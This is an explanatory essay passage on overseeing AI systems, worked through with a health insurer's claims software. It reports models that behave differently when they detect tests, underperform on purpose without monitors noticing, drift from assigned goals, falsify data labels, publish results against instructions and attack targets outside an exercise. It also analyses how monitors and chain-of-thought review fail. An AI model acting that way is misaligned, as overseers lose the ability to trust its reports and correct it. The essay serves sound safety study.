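Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor), doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The odd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it also has to specify which mistakes the person makes and how bad they are. Any reasonable explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the goal is reversed but the planner acts against it, so the behaviour is the same. For the insurer, the counterpart of "aims at correct decisions and is good at reaching them" is "aims at wrong decisions and is hopeless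 at reaching them".

Part of this is argument rather than proof, because "reasonable" has no formal definition and the length of a program depends on the programming language. The overseer of a software system may also have evidence beyond its behaviour, such as how the developer trained it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share enough of these assumptions to agree fairly often about what other people want, but it is less clear that the same assumptions suit a language model.

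An insurer loses nothing by not knowing which of two goals a system has if both lead to the same decision on every possible claim. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole of π, while a real overseer has seen only part of it. The practical danger comes from goals that lead to the same decisions on the claims doctors review but different decisions on other claims.

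### Three systems, one clean record

Suppose that, before watching its new system, the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that it is sound and makes no faults, a 10% chance that it is careless and has a fault rate of 1%, and a 10% chance that it is conditional, meaning it behaves well only while watched. Doctors then review 500 decisions and find no faults.

Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The insurer multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a system would produce 500 faultless decisions, then divides each result by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. For the careless system, that chance is 0.99^500, or about 0.66%.

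| System | Before | Chance of 500 faultless decisions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Conditional | 10% | 100% | 11.1% |

The review has nearly ruled out carelessness. The probability that the system is conditional has risen slightly, because the sound and conditional systems now share most of the probability first given to the careless one. The sound system is still eight times as likely as the conditional one, as it was at the start. Another million faultless decisions would leave the probability of the conditional system at 11.1%, because either system would produce the same record.

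The answer therefore depends heavily on the starting figures. An insurer that began with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a conditional system would end with about 1 in 900. It can't use the record to work out whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 was the better place to start.

A system can behave well only when it is observed, even if it has no plan and no wish to deceive. If doctors reviewed only short files, for example, they would see only good behaviour from a system that handled short files well and long ones badly.

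### An adviser who waits

The same problem arises between people. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through actions, and so benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. This explains how people can keep up long arrangements without a binding contract. The theory also describes when the person benefits from exploiting that reputation.

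A simple case shows how this can happen. A financial adviser earns $1,000 a month from a client, and each month there is a 1% chance that the arrangement ends for unrelated reasons. The adviser can expect about 100 payments, or $100,000 if interest is ignored. A dishonest adviser with access to $20,000 of the client's money will leave it alone, because stealing it would cost more in lost fees. With access to $150,000, stealing pays. A client who hands over more money after every good year will eventually reach that point, and until then the honest and dishonest advisers have identical records. (Keeping the sum low is one remedy, and operators can limit what is at stake in a system's decisions too.)

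How far the comparison applies depends on the software. A classifier that scores one claim at a time, with no memory of the others, can't behave well now in order to act differently later. An agent that works for days, keeps notes and can read about its own situation is a closer match. But the insurer has a similar problem even with the classifier. If it lets the software decide claims under $500, sees a good record and raises the limit to $50,000, it has little evidence of how the software will handle the larger claims.

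### Can AI models recognise a test?

Recent measurements suggest that many models can tell when they are being tested, although the effect on their behaviour varies. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on November 3. They compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test measured whether a model respects a warning that it encounters during a task. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases. Contrary to the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

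A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a planted one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

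*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 11, 2026) reports the feared pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate task whose scoring had an exploitable flaw. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

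Some models also behave differently when told they may be monitored. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and their colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that conflicted with some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when the instructions said that someone might monitor their answers. The average increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o mini, were also much less capable than the best available.

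*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how well models can spot a test without help. Li and colleagues showed 12 models the records of 413 test sessions and 333 sessions of real use, and asked questions such as whether each session served a real need. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. The real sessions came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one developer's traffic. The trend extends to Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few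 months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Testers have begun to discount good results for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable public model, includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a test in 51% of Apollo's samples. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

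Evaluation awareness can make a system look better or worse than it is in use, so an insurer can't correct for it by marking every test result down. Hsu and Arnesen's test made models look worse than they were in use, while an announced benchmark made Fable 5.2 look better.

### Goals that shift during a long run

An agent may also start a task pursuing the goal its operator set and then depart from it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues tested for this in *Technical Report* (2025) by having agents manage a simulated share portfolio. Each agent was told to pursue one goal while messages pressed it towards another. All the agents tended to drift more over long tasks that put them under pressure and required them to adapt. As a run went on, they more readily repeated patterns in the text that had accumulated in their input.

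Newer models are better at keeping to an assigned goal under pressure, but they can still drift from it when they take over from a model that has drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit over 30 rounds while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, while the newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, held to it almost perfectly. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

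In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares that no longer served it. Menon and colleagues also tried two versions of the instructions, the clearer of which said that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to serve the goal. GPT-5-mini returned consistently to the goal with the clearer version but not with the vaguer one. Its apparent change of goal was therefore at least partly a misreading of the instructions, and an overseer who saw only the trades could not have told the difference.

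Drift in these experiments means departure from the operator's goal, which may not be good. In another simulation, an emergency room told its agent to put insured patients first, and drift would have meant moving towards treating the sickest first. The results differed a lot between the two settings, and the researchers ran each experiment only five or ten times. Still, an insurer that hands half-finished files from an old system to a new one would be unwise to rely on a test in which the new system started every file itself.

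### Acceptable steps, unacceptable sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had passed the company's existing tests, but when some OpenAI staff used it under monitoring, it took unwanted actions that those tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published its results on a public site, although its user had asked it to send them only to an internal channel.

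Some of the unwanted behaviour consisted of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something the user would not have approved. A claims agent could do the same by asking a patient for one more document, setting a short but permitted deadline, sending the request to the address on file and closing the claim when no reply came. A reviewer checking any one step might find nothing wrong, but a patient who had just moved into hospital could lose the claim without seeing the request.

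Reviewers therefore need to count whole trajectories rather than individual steps. If an agent takes 500 steps on each task, 30,000 steps make up only 60 trajectories. By the rule of three, 60 faultless trajectories rule out only a fault rate above about 1 in 20, whereas 30,000 faultless independent decisions would rule out a rate above about 1 in 10,000.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but it is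 the company's own account of a short period, and tests built from known failures are best at catching those same failures.

### What else could tell the systems apart?

To tell a sound system from a conditional one, the insurer needs evidence that one would probably produce more often than the other. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If one system refuses a scan because the records show no symptoms, and another refuses it because the patient seems unlikely to appeal, their written reasoning may differ even though they made the same decision.

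Suppose that reading the reasoning behind the 500 decisions would expose a conditional system 80% of the time and would never wrongly flag a sound one. If the doctors read it and find nothing, the chance that the system is conditional falls from 11% to about 2.4%. If the reading would expose a conditional system only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 9%.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that the detection rate may be falling. In its tests, Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to contain incriminating information. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote and could complete more tasks without writing any reasoning. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that it could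 hide its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Some patterns in this activity seem to correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that internal signs of test recognition appeared at a rate of about 29% across the company's audit scenarios. Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5, did not always mention in its written reasoning that it was aware of a test. When Mythos 5 took reckless actions while pursuing a user's goal, its internal activity indicated that it recognised them as transgressions.

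Researchers can suppress the internal patterns linked to tests to see how a model behaves when it is less likely to recognise one. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with little change on other measures. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real life. Examining the model's internals therefore produced another ambiguous result. An insurer also has to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator to carry out such an examination.

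A more direct approach is to make observation look like ordinary use, which matters much more than the length of the review. Suppose a conditional system has a 1% fault rate whenever it classifies a situation as ordinary use, and it misclassifies half of the 500 reviewed decisions that way. A clean record then lowers the chance that the system under review is conditional to about 1%. If a conditional system would misclassify only one decision in 20, the chance stays at about 9%.

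OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 tasks that its staff had earlier given to Codex. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had Astra produce the next turn, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. A judge comparing each replay with the original mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, even after excluding cases in which either model showed such awareness. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can notice small inconsistencies in the simulated tools even when the conversations are real.

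A simpler option for the insurer is to let the system decide real claims, then review a random sample. The system can't treat the sampled claims differently, because they are chosen only after it has decided them. For some patients, the review will come too late. It also reveals little about situations that haven't come up yet, such as the first time the adviser handles a very large sum.

### Overeagerness, error or a hidden aim?

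Most known faults of AI agents don't look like the work of a hidden aim. OpenAI attributes Astra's coding misbehaviour in replayed tasks mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively. Astra received 34 flags at the two highest severity levels, or 0.06% of tasks. None was at the top level, which is reserved for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Only false alarms and artificial cases made to check the monitor have ever triggered that level. In one case, the long-running model that OpenAI paused had openly told its user what it was doing. Anthropic likewise describes the reckless actions of Mythos 5 as serving the user's goals.

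Clearer instructions also reduce misbehaviour, which fits misjudgment better than a fixed hidden aim. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behaviour was due to Astra suspecting that the targets were simulated.

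These findings justify a starting estimate well below 10%, but above zero, that a system deliberately behaves well only under observation. OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's written reasoning to judge misbehaviour, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI also acknowledges that honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from strategic ones by actions alone. Overeagerness also doesn't explain a few cases well. In one simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and repeated the false claims in response to some follow-up questions. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 36 in 100, so such falsification has become much rarer, though Apollo's doubts about low rates apply here too.

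For an insurer, whether a system has a hidden aim affects the remedy more than the immediate loss. An agent that works carefully in short tests and oversteps in long runs behaves conditionally, as in the Bayesian example, even if it hides nothing. Once reviewers know that length makes the difference, they can catch it by including long runs. A system with a hidden aim would be harder to catch, because it might be better than its reviewers at recognising the conditions that change its behaviour.

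## How well do people watch over long periods?

The calculations so far have used a fixed detection rate for the reviewer, such as one half. But people detect fewer faults the longer they watch and the rarer the faults become, and their detection rate can fall further when software has already recommended an answer. Most of the evidence comes from people watching radar screens and searching medical images. Some newer evidence concerns AI agents, but much of it comes from a company that sells such an agent.

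### The first half hour

In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they had to watch a screen for hours for small blips, and they missed more of them the longer they watched.

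Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps and the watcher had to report occasional double steps. In his results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how well tank crews keep watch. Later researchers found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

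Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that he could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect. For the insurer, this favours scheduled breaks over reminders to concentrate.

Psychologists still disagree about what gets worse during a watch. Many of them use signal detection theory, which distinguishes a watcher's sensitivity (how well they can tell faulty decisions from sound ones) from their criterion (how suspicious they must be before reporting a fault). Suppose a doctor's suspicion about the decision on each claim is a number that averages 0 for sound decisions and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The doctor's sensitivity is the distance between the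 two averages, which is 2.

If the doctor flags every decision that scores above 1, they will catch 84% of the faults and wrongly flag 16% of the sound decisions. In 1,000 decisions with 10 faults, that means about 8 faults caught and 157 false alarms. Raising the criterion to 2 cuts the false alarms to about 23, but the doctor then catches only 5 faults, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed. A doctor who has just sent back nearly 20 sound decisions for every real fault has an obvious reason to raise the criterion.

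Many studies find this shift during a watch, with little or no loss of sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes real losses of sensitivity to especially demanding tasks, such as detecting faint signals or following a fast stream of events. Klein and Feltmate add the possibility that the watcher stops looking for a while. Correct reports and false alarms then both fall, which is hard to distinguish from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

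Performance doesn't always decline over long periods of monitoring. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another, people practised for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady. But in that experiment, performance still declined on tasks that required deliberate reasoning, and judging whether a patient needs an operation is that kind of task.

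### When faults are rare

Mackworth's watchers had to catch a signal before it disappeared. The insurer's supervisor has a similar job, following the system's decisions as it makes them. A doctor reviewing a claim file can look at it for as long as the schedule allows, so a different set of experiments is more relevant to the doctor's work.

Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening, where there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

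Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible to it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in practice, radiologists miss as many as 30% of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95%. Both rates reflect the difficulty of the images as well as the rarity of the targets, so they don't show how many of the misses are due to rarity.

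Wolfe's group later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together, making searchers respond more slowly, and adding other targets that appeared often. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. For an insurer, then, adding a second reviewer or setting a minimum time for each file may not solve the problem.

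Inattention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and measured how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If that is also true of claims reviewers, a doctor may have a file open for 20 minutes and still not examine it properly.

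### Agreeing with the software

A doctor who reviews the claims system's decisions usually sees its recommendation before forming an opinion. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before making up their own minds, which is called anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who use AI look for shortcuts when they judge its work. Some take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

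Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose a doctor judges 95% of claims correctly, the software judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether to pay a claim, the doctor is right 68% of the time. If the developer then improves the software to 99%, the doctor is right in only 16% of disagreements. A doctor who notices this might sensibly stop objecting, but would then catch none of the software's mistakes. If someone has time, reviewing each disputed claim again avoids having to choose between the two opinions.

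### Skills that go unused

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As an automated system does more of the work, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. The operator still has to take over when the system fails, often in the most unusual and difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this problem now applies to people who oversee AI agents.

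The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

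The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the difference. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors' unaided performance had declined.

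A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they used such software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and were at 36.3% after losing it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the 36.3% was not significantly different from the original 31.9%.

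The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients during the later period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. In that case, the loss could still persist for an operator who keeps using its system. The Norwegian trial also could not rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

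### Why a better system can have a worse overseer

Improving the software makes several of these problems worse. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on each file, as in the earlier example, gets through 24 files in an eight-hour day. If the fault rate falls from 1% to 1 in 10,000, the doctor goes from coming across a fault about every four working days to waiting more than a year and a half for one. By then the doctor has little reason to expect a fault and little recent practice in recognising one, and has probably learned that the software is usually right when the two disagree.

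Patients may still be better off when faults are rarer, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In Wolfe's experiment, 1,000 images with a target in half of them would contain 500 targets, and people would miss 35. With a target in 1% of the images, there would be 10 targets, and people would miss 3. If the insurer's doctors miss 7% of faults at a fault rate of 1%, then 7 faults get past them in every 10,000 decisions. If the fault rate drops to 1 in 10,000, only one fault gets past them in the same number of decisions, even if they miss every fault.

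This becomes dangerous if the system gets worse again. Suppose the doctors now catch only a fifth of faults, and a bad update returns the fault rate to 1%. Until they readjust, they will miss 80 faults in every 10,000 decisions, compared with 7 when the system was last that bad. An operator who keeps human reviewers mainly to guard against such a failure therefore can't judge how well they will do it by how well they did when faults were common.

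### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of how well people oversee an AI agent. Its programming agent, Claude Code, could ask users for permission before acting on their computers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Anthropic was replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary request for permission was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

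The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the vigilance research, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start.

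A clean record is much weaker evidence when reviewers miss most faults. If reviewers catch every fault, it takes 30,000 decisions without a detected fault to rule out a fault rate above 1 in 10,000. It takes about 220,000 if they catch 13.6% of faults, and 600,000 if they catch 5%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. That may have made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers had coding work to do while they reviewed commands, so the 13.6% figure probably doesn't apply to a doctor whose only job is to review claims.

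Anthropic also reports data from real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose how to run their sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. They may read plans more closely because plans explain what the agent intends and come up less often. But they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't directly measure attention.

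Many Claude Code users have changed their settings to get fewer approval requests. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version allowed it to run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. An operator that relies on approval requests as a safeguard needs to know how many of its staff still receive them.

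### Interrupting instead of approving

Approving fewer actions doesn't necessarily mean overseeing an agent less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of how people use Claude Code, found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it.)

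Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach could be a better use of attention, because a person who follows the whole task might notice that the agent has misunderstood it, which would be hard to see from a series of requests to run individual commands. Their approach also suits work that can be undone, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its other customers were irreversible.

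However, the figures don't show that experienced users catch more faults. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same results, saying that these users "don't intervene much more often". Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more help. To find out whether their way of working is safer, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in their sessions and count how many the users stopped in time.

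How well people watch also depends on how long each turn lasts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, too short for much of a vigilance decrement. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, so anyone who watched a 45-minute turn from beginning to end would have been past that point. People probably do something else while they wait.

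An agent can help with its own oversight by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions direct a person's attention to a particular problem, but the agent has to recognise the problem first, so it won't ask about instructions it has confidently misread.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company would benefit if regulators agreed, but the test with 1,053 testers gives its position some support. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings come mainly from software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. An insurer can't test a refusal to cover an operation that way, so its overseers may have to step in before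 the refusal takes effect.

### How agent design wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they put much of the blame on the way developers build agents. A user has to get a job done and oversee the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop paying close attention. As people do less of the work, they also lose track of the details they would need to judge the next request.

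Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that training could make this worse, though they do not measure it in a working product. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training on those approvals may teach the agent to produce more such plans. The next users would then have even less reason to look closely. An agent that could predict what people were unlikely to inspect might also keep its failures there.

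In reply to objections, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person can oversee only by keeping track of a whole plan as it unfolds. Better explanations and records may not solve the problem either, since people rarely study them in detail and an explanation can itself persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. Nor do Mitchell and colleagues think that better-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary soon, partly because users with different needs will want different things from the same agent.

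Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case about attention than about lasting damage to people's abilities. Decades of experiments support the claim that people are poor at watching for rare events. The evidence that using AI erodes skill includes users' own reports and early studies, but the Norwegian colonoscopy trial is evidence against this. Mitchell and colleagues are also arguing for a position, and they call for more research on the remedies they propose.

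Some of those remedies change what the overseer sees. The insurer could have doctors record their own decision on a claim before seeing the software's recommendation, so that it would not anchor their judgment. The developer could group related actions so that a person reviews finished work instead of approving each step. It could also set firm limits on what the agent may do alone, so that people spend their attention on decisions that need judgment. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike tools that make them think harder, so operators may have to require them.

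Other remedies change the job. Reviewers could take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly decide claims without the software. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets that reward fast approval and keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewing role. Mackworth found that breaks help, but neither colonoscopy study tested whether regular unaided work preserves skill. The Polish doctors' results fell even though they still did some examinations without the software.

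An operator can also measure how closely its reviewers check files. If they spend less time on each file while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped looking closely. A more direct test is to plant known faults among the files and count how many the reviewers catch. If planted faults made up 1% of the files, each of the insurer's doctors would see one about every four working days, even if the software almost never made a mistake. Planted faults, together with prompt feedback, might keep the doctors more alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may misuse them to judge staff.

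Planted faults would also give the insurer an estimate of the detection rate that the rule of three requires. If doctors caught 60 out of 100, their true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. But the estimate would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and only while the insurer kept planting them at the same rate. If it stopped to save money, the doctors would again be looking for something they almost never see, and their detection rate would probably fall.

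## What does monitoring cost, and can other AI systems do it?

An insurer that plants faults and schedules breaks still has to pay for its reviewers' time. The daily cost of human review is the product of four numbers:

decisions per day × share reviewed × hours per review × hourly wage

The insurer's system decides 5,000 claims a day. Suppose a doctor needs 20 minutes to judge a file properly and costs the insurer $100 an hour. Checking every decision would take 1,667 hours a day, the work of 208 doctors. It would cost about $167,000 a day, or $61 million a year, and that cost scales in proportion to both the time per file and the wage. With 208 doctors reading every file, the insurer would have little need for the software, because the doctors could decide the claims themselves.

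If the doctors check a random 2% of decisions, they review 100 files a day. That takes just over four doctors and costs about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

### What a sample leaves out

A random sample is a good way to measure how often the system goes wrong. If 1% of decisions are faults and the doctors catch every fault they see, 100 days of sampling gives 10,000 reviews and an estimate that is probably within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. The precision depends on the number of files reviewed and hardly at all on the number of claims, so an insurer ten times as large could get an equally precise estimate with the same four doctors.

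But a 2% sample prevents very few faults, since 98% of decisions take effect without review. Suppose the fault rate is 1 in 1,000, so the system makes five faults a day, and the doctors catch half of the faults they see. They will find one fault every 20 days, and the system will make 100 in that time. At a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, they will find one every 200 days.

Each review costs about $33, so the insurer pays about $67,000 for every fault its doctors catch at a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, and about $670,000 at 1 in 10,000. Reviewing only a sample doesn't change these figures, because it reduces the cost and the number of faults caught by the same proportion.

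The insurer can do better by choosing which files to review. If the system refuses one claim in ten, the same 100 reviews would cover 20% of refusals if they were spent only on refusals. In a state that requires a person to review every refusal, this insurer would need 500 reviews a day, which would take about 21 doctors and cost about $17,000 a day. That is a tenth of the cost of full review, and it covers the decisions most likely to harm patients. The insurer would still need to review some approvals at random, because reviewing refusals would not reveal wrongful approvals.

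### When output outruns the reviewers

Software companies already face this problem, because AI can write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can check before the company adopts them.

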